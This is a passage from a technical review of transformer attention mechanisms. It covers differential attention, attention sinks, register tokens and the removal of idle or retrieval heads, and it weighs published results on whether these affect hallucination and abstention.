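The two models differed much less in general ability, averaging 55.4% and 56.2% on seven standard benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt. An 11-point gap on the hallucination tests is therefore unlikely to come from greater knowledge or skill, and likely to come from better retrieval. *Differential Transformer* suggests that the gains may come from better focus on essential information.

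The judge marks a wrong answer about a document as a failure whether the model misread the right passage or missed it and invented something, so the verdict can't separate the two errors. A more informative test would remove the answer from the document. Better retrieval couldn't help then, so any remaining difference between models would reflect how readily each one responds that the document doesn't contain the answer.

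The tests also involve a different kind of noise. The conjecture's second link is about noise from heads with nothing relevant to read, whereas in these tests something relevant was always present and the ordinary model gave too much attention to the text around it. At most, the results support a related claim, that irrelevant material entering through attention makes a model's statements about a document less accurate. They don't show that letting heads contribute nothing would help, because the heads that performed better had no direct way to do that.

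### What the subtraction does

Later researchers have examined the mechanism more closely than the hallucination result. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own models because the original weights were not public. Each model had 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 30 billion tokens. The differential model averaged 42.9% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary one. This is weak support for the design, though at this size both models scored close to chance on several benchmarks.

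Kong and colleagues found some evidence of cancellation. A head's two sets of weights were similar overall but differed more on the tokens with the most attention, so subtracting one set from the other mainly removes the less important part. But outside the lowest layers, fewer of the resulting weights were close to zero than in the ordinary model, and many were negative. For example, in a sentence where the model had to work out who received something, a head gave a negative weight to the name of the giver. Such a head uses the irrelevant name as evidence against an answer rather than ignoring it, so it still contributes to the output.

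They also credit the design with less duplication between heads and smoother training. *NDT* (2026) goes further and rejects cancellation as the main explanation. It proposes that the two sets of weights specialise in different aspects of the text and that a model should combine them without opposing one to the other.

The same team used these findings to modify models already trained by others. In about half the heads, their method subtracts a learned transformation of the head's output from that output. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy at retrieving a planted fact rose from 66.9% to 78.3%. The model's average score on the 11 benchmarks rose by four points, but well over half of that gain came from a single test of what pronouns refer to. The evaluation did not include hallucination or calibration.

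Ordinary models may already do some of this subtraction. Ye and colleagues point out that two ordinary heads could do it if one head's final matrix were the exact negative of the other's, but they assume that training rarely produces this solution. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of ordinary heads whose outputs point in nearly opposite directions, so attention that both give to the same position largely cancels, as it would in a differential head. If such pairs are common in language models, one head already removes some of the unwanted material that another head in the same layer writes, before it can affect later layers. That would weaken the conjecture's second link.

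### Variants for images

In *Differential MultiModal Transformers*, Li, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters that reads both images and text, to use differential attention. They aimed to reduce hallucination but did not measure it. On ordinary questions about pictures, the adapted model scored 51.9 and a conventionally fine-tuned one scored 53.2. They also tested both models on 200 examples of finding which of four small pictures matched a caption. The adapted model was right 34.7% of the time and the other 30.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference between the two models could easily be chance.

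Even a larger gap would say little about noise cancellation. To preserve what PaliGemma had learned, Li and colleagues reused the same query and key for both sets of weights. The subtraction then becomes

$$a_{ij} - \lambda\, a_{ij} = (1 - \lambda)\, a_{ij}$$

which scales every weight equally and cannot cancel one position more than another. The normalisation that follows then removes the scaling as well. Any real difference between the models would have to come from something else, such as the normalisation itself or the new feed-forward layers that the adapted model also received.

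Subtraction can also make a model easier to mislead. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) consider a small input change that shifts both sets of weights equally strongly. With λ at 0.8, the difference between the sets moves 0.2 times as far as either set if they shift in the same direction, but 1.8 times as far if they shift in opposite directions. They argue that training encourages opposite shifts, because the first set should rise where the second falls. In image models, attacks designed to cause errors generally worked at least as well against differential attention as against ordinary attention, although stacking many layers gave some protection against small changes. They also repeat the claim that differential attention reduces contextual hallucination, but their only evidence for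 it is the 2024 tests.

### Successors that allow near-silence

The second version of the design, published in January 2026, drops the normalisation. It also computes λ separately for each head from the current token, using a sigmoid to keep it between zero and one. The total weight of 1 − λ now carries through to the output, so a head can contribute almost nothing. If its two sets of weights match and λ is 0.99, its output is 1% of an ordinary head's.

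Both conditions matter. With λ close to one, subtracting the second set of weights, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), from the first, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), leaves about (0.3, −0.1, −0.2). These sum to zero, but the output is not zero unless the values happen to cancel.

Ye and colleagues report that allowing outputs near zero was particularly important because it can help eliminate attention sinks and makes training more stable. After a trillion tokens, the new models' loss was 0.02 to 0.03 nats lower than ordinary models'. The first version, which could not silence its heads directly, had a similar advantage at 1.4 billion parameters, though the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison. The larger models were still in training at the time, and the published results include no hallucination or calibration test.

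*Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), from the company Motif Technologies, changes how the design divides attention heads between signal and noise. It notes that few large models had adopted the original, and attributes this to the requirement that half of a model's attention capacity go to estimating noise. Giving three times as many heads to the signal as to the noise raised average benchmark scores by 0.9% relative to an even split, while a ratio of eleven to one lowered them by 2%. All the models compared used differential attention, and they were tested on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

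*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that combines this uneven split with a λ computed for each token and an output gate, so a head's output can approach zero in two ways. The abstract claims "calibrated abstention" and strong results on hallucination-sensitive tests. But it lists calibrated abstention among the capabilities that the company combined in post-training, so the attention design may not have contributed to it. In the matched comparison of attention designs, which used models of about 10 billion parameters, the new design reached a given training loss with 9% fewer tokens than a version without subtraction. This result doesn't show whether the design made the model more likely to decline to answer.

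## Register tokens and the two uses of an attention sink

Gates, sink logits and the second version of differential attention change how a head computes its output, whereas a register token only gives heads something else to attend to. It is an extra learned token that represents no word or part of an image. Registers come from research on image models, where they turned out to hold information, but they also seem a natural place for a head to send unneeded attention.

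### Outliers in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information about the whole image, and every token can attend to every other. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigates a weakness of DINOv2, a Meta model trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 did well on most tasks but poorly with LOST, a method that locates objects using a model's patch representations.

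Darcet and colleagues found that about 2.4% of DINOv2's patches had states roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training. They were mostly patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. To find out what information the outliers held, the researchers trained linear classifiers on one token at a time.

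| What the classifier had to predict | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet category of the image | 65.8% | 69.0% |

An outlier thus holds less information about its own patch and more about the whole image than an ordinary token does. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn which patches are redundant and reuse their tokens as storage. As a remedy, they added a few learned tokens to the input to serve as storage and discarded them at the end.

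Training with four registers removed the outliers from all three types of model. DINOv2's success rate at locating objects in one image collection rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. The rate for DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, rose from 11.7% to 27.1%, but the rate for OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. Some later designs include registers by default, such as *ViT-5* (2026), which has four.

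### Registers without retraining

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward layer. This let them add a register to an already trained model. They appended a token of zeros, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set the neurons' activations to zero at every other token. The outliers then moved to the new token. In DINOv2, success at locating objects rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version Meta trained with registers.

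When Jiang and colleagues removed the outliers by zeroing the neurons, without adding a token, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. This may be because heads read information from the outliers, or because they need somewhere harmless to send their attention.

### Silent sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues distinguish these two uses. A silent sink, which they call an adaptive NOP (short for "no operation"), has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds roughly the same vector at every position. Both produce the same pattern of attention weights.

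Their first lemma shows that the value norm can separate the two. Suppose that, at a group of positions, a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its weight and has an output no longer than δ. If *V* is the length of the longest value, the sink's value satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

The other tokens share at most ε of the weight, so together they contribute a vector no longer than ε*V*. The sink's contribution can be no longer than δ + ε*V*, because the other tokens could not cancel the excess. With *V* at 1 and both ε and δ at 0.05, that limit is 0.1, and since the sink's weight is at least 0.95, its value has length at most 0.105. If the sink is perfect and the output is exactly zero, the sink's value must be zero. Ran-Milo's theorem shows that on some tasks a silent head must use a sink, and this lemma shows that a head can't be silent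 while attending to a strong sink with a large value.

The second diagnostic looks at the head's outputs across positions. If a broadcast sink takes nearly all the weight, each output is close to a multiple of the sink's value, so all the outputs lie almost along one line. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank. If *U* is a matrix with one row for each position's output, then

$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U \rVert_F^2}{\lVert U \rVert_2^2}$$

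The numerator is the sum of all the squared entries, and the denominator is the largest part of that sum along any single direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the outputs lie along one line and 10 if they spread equally over ten perpendicular directions. A sink with an ordinary value norm and a stable rank near 1 is therefore probably broadcasting.

Broadcasting also need not cause the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues describe, because adding the same vector at every position leaves the differences between positions unchanged.

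### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on one task that requires silence and another that requires broadcasting. In the silence task, a single head receives 32 random tokens. It must output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed plane and reproduce the others. In all the runs they tested, the head learned a sink with a value near zero, though it could have learned to average values that cancel. The sink formed fastest when half the tokens required an output of zero, but it also formed when only 10% did, and when the target was a much smaller output instead of zero.

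In a variant of this task, the model had a dedicated token that it could use as a sink. Positions that required silence gave this token 99.3% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.2%. The token's value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's.

In the broadcast task, a model with two attention layers must find the token that extends furthest in a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it at every position. The chosen token became a sink wherever it was in the sequence, and it received 97% of the attention in the second layer.

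Fesser and colleagues then changed either the sink's value or the attention it received. The table shows the mean squared error after each change. For the broadcast task, the results are for the second layer's sink.

| Change | Error in silence task | Error in broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 | 2.01 |
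| Redirect attention to other tokens | 0.144 | 2.27 |

Zeroing the sink's value does not harm a silent sink but ruins a broadcast sink. In the broadcast task, replacing the sink's value with the one from another sequence moved the output most of the way to that sequence's correct answer, and the error against that answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. The sink's value therefore carried the specific content that the model had to distribute.

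### Both kinds in DINOv2

In the large and giant versions of DINOv2, the CLS token is the main sink in early layers, and patch tokens are the main sinks in deeper ones. Only certain heads use sinks. In the large version, some heads use them for nearly 80% of images, while heads next to them never do.

In the giant version, the sinks in the early and middle layers mostly have values less than a fifth as long as other tokens', which suggests silence. Those in deeper layers have values of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near 1, which suggests broadcasting. Fesser and colleagues also found both kinds of sink in OpenAI's CLIP.

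Interventions on these trained models supported the classification. Zeroing the value of a silent sink barely changed the final patch representations, but giving it an ordinary value or blocking attention to it changed them much more. Zeroing the value of a broadcast sink or blocking attention to it had a large effect, but replacing its value with the one from a different image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. The tested heads therefore seem to add much the same vector for every image.

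This can be compatible with Darcet and colleagues' finding that outliers hold information about the whole image, because a linear classifier uses a token's entire state, whereas a head uses only what its value matrix extracts. A token can encode the type of aircraft in an image even if a particular head extracts the same constant from it every time. Since each head has its own value matrix, one token could also be a silent sink for one head and a broadcast sink for another.

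A constant vector is also a poor candidate for the noise in the conjecture's second link, because later layers can learn to compensate for it. Irrelevant content that changes from input to input is harder to compensate for.

### How registers and gates change the sinks

In a version of DINOv2-giant with four registers, the registers took over nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks on patches and the CLS token. Most of these register sinks had very short value vectors, while a smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and a stable rank near 1. The registers therefore moved both kinds of sink without eliminating either.

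An output gate has a different effect because it gives a head a direct way to contribute nothing but no new way to broadcast. Fesser and colleagues trained image models with and without the kind of gate that worked best for Qiu and colleagues. They also tried a global pathway, a separate branch that combines all the tokens into one vector and adds it back at every position. A training penalty discouraged the attention heads from doing the same thing.

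| Model | Silent sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Output gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate eliminated silent sinks but greatly increased the number of broadcast sinks. The evidence for the increase is stronger. These counts include any sink that receives at least half the attention from at least 90% of positions. When Fesser and colleagues required at least half the attention from every position, broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56 per image, but the ordinary model had only 0.02 silent sinks per image, which left little room for a decrease. They also trained only one model of each design, and the two with a global pathway started from different initial settings.

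In the language models of Qiu and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, gates removed most of the attention to the first token, which makes sense if those sinks were mostly silent. The image models show that a gate does not always reduce sinks and may change how a model shares information between positions.

A separate set of experiments, with three models of each design, suggests that registers do more than provide a place for unneeded attention. On a test of labelling each part of an image, the ordinary models scored 43.8, those with registers 49.9, those with an output gate 48.0 and those with both 52.2. Registers therefore added 4.2 points even to models with a gate, which should have made them largely redundant if they served only to let heads contribute nothing.

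### A strong sink is not proof of abstention

Attention weights alone therefore cannot show whether a head is abstaining, however strong the sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* counts a token as a sink only if it contributes little information relative to the attention it receives. This definition would exclude broadcast sinks, but a study that identifies sinks from attention weights will still include them.

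Models that combine images and text show both uses. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten such models. In seven, a few image tokens received between a quarter and four-fifths of the attention that went to the image, whatever the question. In four of these seven, removing the sinks by editing their keys sent the attention back to a sink in the text. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, because the image sinks had passed on almost nothing.

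In the other three models, from Google's Gemma 4 family, most layers let a token attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so the question is too far from the sink in the text to attend to it. Image tokens serve as sinks instead, but they have ordinary values that dominate the attention output of those layers. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text.

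Gemma 4 is a plausible example of the forced output in the conjecture. Heads that cannot reach a silent sink attend to something else and write its content into the residual stream, though that content may be useful to the model rather than noise.

Sinks that form in an image encoder can carry useful content. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA, an open model that passes an image encoder's output to a language model. In the language model, each of the encoder's outlier tokens received about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token. Giving the language model only the outliers worked well for questions about the whole scene, while removing them improved its answers about small details.

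Registers also carry information about the image. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained networks to reconstruct images from DINOv2's output. Adding four registers to the full set of patches improved the main measure of image quality by 9.5%. A network given only the registers recovered some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects. Keeping the patches but replacing the registers with those from a recoloured version of the image shifted the reconstruction's colours towards the new ones.

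### Detecting unfamiliar images

The closest test of registers and uncertainty uses images unlike any in a classifier's training data. A classifier should have low confidence on such images, so that a system can reject them. Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, kept DINOv2 models fixed and trained a linear classifier on their output to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then tested it on six collections of other images, including textures, house numbers and scenes.

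The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the model had no registers, and the classifier read the CLS token and the average of the patches. The second added registers to the model, but the classifier did not read them. In the third, the classifier read the average of the registers instead of the average of the patches.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that the system wrongly accepted, averaged over the six collections, with its confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The confidence score was either the classifier's highest probability or its "energy", which depends on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its output scores.

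| Model size and confidence score | No registers | Registers present but not read | Registers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant, highest probability | 39.2 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| Large, highest probability | 40.1 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Base, highest probability | 40.0 | 37.1 | 33.5 |
| Giant, energy | 24.7 | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| Large, energy | 43.8 | 24.8 | 21.6 |
| Base, energy | 58.5 | 28.6 | 23.0 |

When the score was the highest probability, having registers reduced the share of images wrongly accepted by 1 to 3 percentage points, and reading them reduced it by another 4 or 5. When the score was energy, having registers made a far larger difference of 19 points in the large model and 30 in the base model.

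The choice of score matters because softmax discards the overall level of the output scores, as it does in an attention head, while energy retains that level. In the models with registers, energy did better than the highest probability at every size, so the level evidently helps to distinguish unfamiliar images. But without registers, energy did worse in two of the three models.

These results show that registers can accompany better detection of unfamiliar inputs, but not that silent heads are the reason. A classifier that reads the registers gets extra information about the image. Even when the classifier doesn't read them, registers change the patch average it does read, because they remove outliers from the patches. Each model size also had only one pair of models, trained separately, and Jiang and colleagues warn that small differences between such models may come from the training run.

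Rejecting strange images is also a different skill from recognising a gap in knowledge, as it was for Kanber's model with nonsense questions.

### Registers and hallucination

A search found only one direct test of whether registers affect hallucination, by Jiang and colleagues. They added a register to the image encoder of an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model, without retraining, and ran eight benchmarks. The score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, rose from 28.6 to 29.4. The other seven scores changed by at most 0.5 in either direction, and the average stayed at 46.2, so the rise could easily be chance. The register also never reached the language model, so that model's heads had no new token to attend to.

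A larger effect might appear with a different encoder. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that SigLIP2, an encoder used in many recent models, has no trained registers and has much more severe outliers than DINOv2. There is some reason to test this, because *DAMRO* (2024) found that attention to encoder outliers correlates with descriptions of objects that are not in the image.

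The search found no test that measured how registers affect false answers, calibration or refusals in a text-only language model. In the closest experiment, by Wang, a learned token at the start of the text barely changed the loss of small models.

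## Idle heads and what happens when heads are removed

A strong sink may carry information, so attention weights alone can't show that a head is idle. A more direct test is to set the head's output to zero and see what changes. This test also bears on the conjecture's second link. If heads add harmful noise to the residual stream when they have nothing relevant to read, removing their output should improve the model's performance.

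### How strong sinks are in trained models

Kaul et al. found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium and 73% in Llama 3.1-8B. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead counted the heads with a sink, which they defined as heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention, averaged over a text of 64 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would average about 7%. The table shows the share of heads with a sink on three kinds of input.

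| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

A head that has a sink in this sense can be far from silent, since it counts even if it gives the first token only 31% of its attention and other tokens more than two-thirds. Kaul et al.'s average share of 73% for Llama 3.1-8B is a better guide to output. If the first token's value is close to zero, that share means heads pass on what they read from other tokens at about 27% of full strength, averaged over heads and positions.

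Sinks also weaken as texts get longer. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few heads in Qwen2.5-7B gave the first token over 80% of their attention on web pages of varying length, but almost none did on exam prompts of about 3,000 tokens. That model also tends to use the second token as its sink, so a measure based on the first token misses those sinks.

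The last column of the table reflects how the models encode position. When every token is the same, the Llama and Mistral models compute the same state at every position, so the first position does not stand out. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, and its sink depends on the first position's vector. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first position received 56% of attention in layers 4 to 11 of the smallest GPT-2. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut that share to 2%, while erasing the first token's encoding left it at 56%. Other models have sinks without such vectors, so their sinks must form in another way.

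Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters, and sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They then gave each head an extra learned key whose value they fixed, much like Miller's phantom key.

| Length of the extra key's value | Heads with a sink at the extra key | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 4% |
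| 20 | 1.5% | 26% |

The models' loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72, compared with 3.73 for an ordinary model. Training evidently leads heads to attend to the provided sink when it writes nothing, and to attend elsewhere when it would write a large constant vector. This supports the view that idle heads in an ordinary trained model already write fairly little.

Training a model to be an assistant barely affects sinks. In Llama 3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink both before and after this training. Kaul et al. found that the first token's share of attention in Llama 3.1-8B fell from 73% to 70%. Sandoval-Segura et al. also found little change in several other measures of inactivity. This training often makes calibration worse, but a change in how idle the heads are is unlikely to explain the resulting overconfidence.

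### Dormant on prose, active on code

Some heads are idle on one kind of text and active on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes one in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. On Wikipedia articles it attends almost entirely to a sink, and zeroing its output hardly changes the model's loss. On computer code from GitHub it attends to other tokens, and zeroing its output makes the model's predictions much worse. Many other heads also depend on the kind of text, but the researchers chose this one because it is easy to describe what activates it.

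They had predicted such heads from a toy task. A small model with one attention head and one feed-forward layer learned sequences of characters that mostly followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. The exceptions came after three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, where the next character repeated the one before the trigger. The feed-forward layer learned the letter pairs and the head learned the copying. At every character that wasn't a trigger, the head attended to the start marker, whose value vector had become very small.

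Guo and colleagues conclude that a head goes dormant on a given text when the rest of the model can already predict the next token and the head would make the prediction worse by reading from ordinary tokens. This is the situation the conjecture describes, but here training sends the head's attention to a sink and shrinks the sink's value, which removes most of the harm.

The same two changes occurred together in OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In layer 24, on a short test sentence, the sinks' share of attention rose quickly to between 90% and 100% and stayed there, while their values kept shrinking between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An early copy of a model may therefore produce more forced output than the finished one.

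### Zeroing the heads that do least

In 2019, before the term "attention sink" existed, two groups working on machine translation, one led by Elena Voita and the other by Paul Michel, showed that they could remove heads from trained transformers with little loss of quality. Voita's group trained a gate for each head that could switch it off, and concluded in its paper's title that "specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned". Michel's group ranked heads by an importance score.

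Both groups removed heads permanently. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead chose which heads to zero separately for each input, which suits heads that are idle only on some texts. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

They compared 12 criteria for calling a head inactive, based on six measurements:

- its average attention to the first token
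- how concentrated its attention is on a few tokens
- the length of the first token's value
- the average length of all its values
- the length of its output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

Each measurement gave two criteria, one using the raw number and one dividing it by the average for the heads in the same layer. The most reliable criterion was the average output length relative to the layer:

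$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert y_i^{(h)} \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{H}\sum_{h'} \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert y_i^{(h')} \rVert} < \tau$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *H* is the number of heads in the layer, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 0.1, a head counts as inactive when the length of its output is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

The table shows the largest share of heads that the researchers could zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original.

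| Model | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by the best other criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2-7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average in the last column is slightly inflated, because it uses the criterion that worked best for each model on the same test. Fu and colleagues cite this work and another study for the claim that a model can lose over 25% of its heads and keep its accuracy. Some of the 14 models reached that level on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but the average was 21%. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the average was 14%.

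Attention to the first token was an especially poor criterion in the OLMo 2 models, which tend to split their attention sink between two tokens. On MMLU, a head in the Instruct model could rank in the top 15% by this criterion while giving the first token only 7.7% of its attention, so many of the selected heads were attending mostly to other tokens.

The output criterion also selected heads that were not silent. To mark 15% of the same model's heads as inactive, the researchers had to set τ at 0.46, so some of the zeroed heads were producing outputs almost half as long as the layer's average. Accuracy still stayed within 1%, which shows that a head can be dispensable on a particular test without being silent.

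### Redundant, dormant or unused

A head may be dispensable because another head has the same effect. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and each of two heads adds 2 to the score of the right one. With both heads, the right answer leads by 3. If either head is zeroed, the lead falls to 1 and the model still answers correctly. If both are zeroed, the wrong answer leads by 1. Zeroing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the model needs at least one of them to answer correctly.

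Alternatively, the head may be dormant on the test data. Someone who tested the layer 16 head in Llama 2 only on Wikipedia would conclude that the model could do without it, and removing it would then damage the model's ability to write code. A head can also be dormant at most positions within one text. Averaging over the text makes such a head look inactive, even if it is essential at the few positions where it acts.

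The third possibility is that the head never learned to do much during training. Fu and colleagues scored each head by one minus its average attention to the sink, or by the average value of its gate if it had one. Some heads scored consistently high and many scored very low in Llama 3.1-8B, which uses ordinary attention, in gpt-oss-20B, which uses sink logits, and in Qwen3-Next, which uses output gates. Giving heads a built-in way to contribute nothing therefore does not prevent this imbalance. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves, the imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off. Their penalty for uneven use improved accuracy, which suggests that some of the idle heads could have been useful.

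Accuracy on a narrow task can't distinguish these cases. For each MMLU question, the evaluator runs the model once and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. This doesn't test whether the model can write a coherent paragraph or stay faithful to a long document. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that generating text is a harsher test, because wrongly zeroing a single head can ruin everything the model writes afterwards.

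### Switching off the heads that retrieve

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a narrow test can miss. It also examines whether the model's answers are faithful to its input, which makes it more relevant to honesty than most work on removing heads.

Their starting point was the needle-in-a-haystack test. A researcher inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. In one example, the needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model wrote its answer, Wu and colleagues checked which token each head attended to most. If that token was in the needle and was also the one the model wrote next, they counted the head as copying it. A head's retrieval score is

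$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g* with subscript *h* is the set of tokens that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten depths. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and they call these retrieval heads. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero.

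They then switched off heads in order of retrieval score and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on new needle tests below 50. Removing random heads lowered scores much less. The random heads are a rather weak control, because many heads contribute little on any given text. A stricter control would remove heads whose outputs were as large as those of the retrieval heads.

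With a few retrieval heads turned off, the model left out part of the needle, for instance mentioning the sandwich but not the park. As more were turned off, it increasingly invented answers, such as going to the beach, which were fluent and plausible but had nothing to do with the text.

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B Instruct on questions about recent news articles, chosen so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Switching off retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Wu and colleagues report two drops, of 9.2% and 23.1%. Switching off random heads had no significant effect.

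Removing retrieval heads barely changed accuracy on MMLU when the model had to answer immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, removing them lowered accuracy substantially, because the model kept missing details in the question. Testing only immediate answers would have made these heads seem unnecessary.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the copying score detects only literal copying, so it may miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. Heads outside Wu and colleagues' list may therefore also help with retrieval. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which aims to improve retrieval heads in long-context models, still uses the copying score to find them.

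### Silence that accompanies invention

With its retrieval heads switched off, the model often gave a confident-sounding answer that the text didn't support. This counts against a simple reading of the conjecture, on which silent heads make a model more honest. A switched-off head abstains completely, so on that reading the model might have given replies such as "the text doesn't say".

Wu and colleagues also looked at intact models. When one invented an answer, its retrieval heads were attending mostly to the first token. That token's value vector is usually small, so the heads probably contributed almost nothing. The model still gave an answer even though these heads had failed to retrieve the needle.

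This second observation is only a correlation. The heads may have attended to the sink because earlier layers had failed to mark the needle as relevant, in which case their inactivity was a result of that earlier failure. The masking experiment is better evidence of cause, but switching off 50 useful heads puts the model in a condition that never occurred in training. The model might respond differently when retrieval fails without masking.

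Still, both results fit the earlier point that a model needs active heads and layers to produce a refusal. A retrieval head that outputs zeros doesn't by itself show that a search failed, because the output is the same when no search was needed. Later layers could learn to treat the missing contribution as a warning, but these models evidently hadn't learned to do so reliably.

The invented answers are contextual hallucinations. Wu and colleagues did not test questions that neither the text nor the model's memory could answer, so their experiments show that certain heads must be active when a model reads a document, but not whether silencing other heads would reduce confabulation.

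### Summarisers with fewer weights

Pruning, another kind of removal, had the opposite effect. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied two pruning methods to five instruction-tuned models and tested them on five collections of documents. To their surprise, the pruned models hallucinated less than the originals. Their analysis suggests that pruned models rely more on the source document when summarizing.

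This doesn't show that idle heads cause hallucination, because the researchers removed individual parameters, not whole heads. A head that loses some of its parameters still produces an output, and its attention weights still sum to one. The pruning might have weakened the models' knowledge from training more than their ability to use the document, so the document had more influence on the summary. If so, the same pruning could make confabulation worse on questions without a document, where the model has only what it learned in training.

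The results for pruned summarisers are also consistent with the retrieval-head experiments. Wu and colleagues removed the parts of the model that carry information from the document, whereas pruning apparently left those parts working well enough. Both results make sense if contextual hallucination depends on how strongly the document influences the answer, rather than on how many heads are idle.

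### How much harm the idle output does

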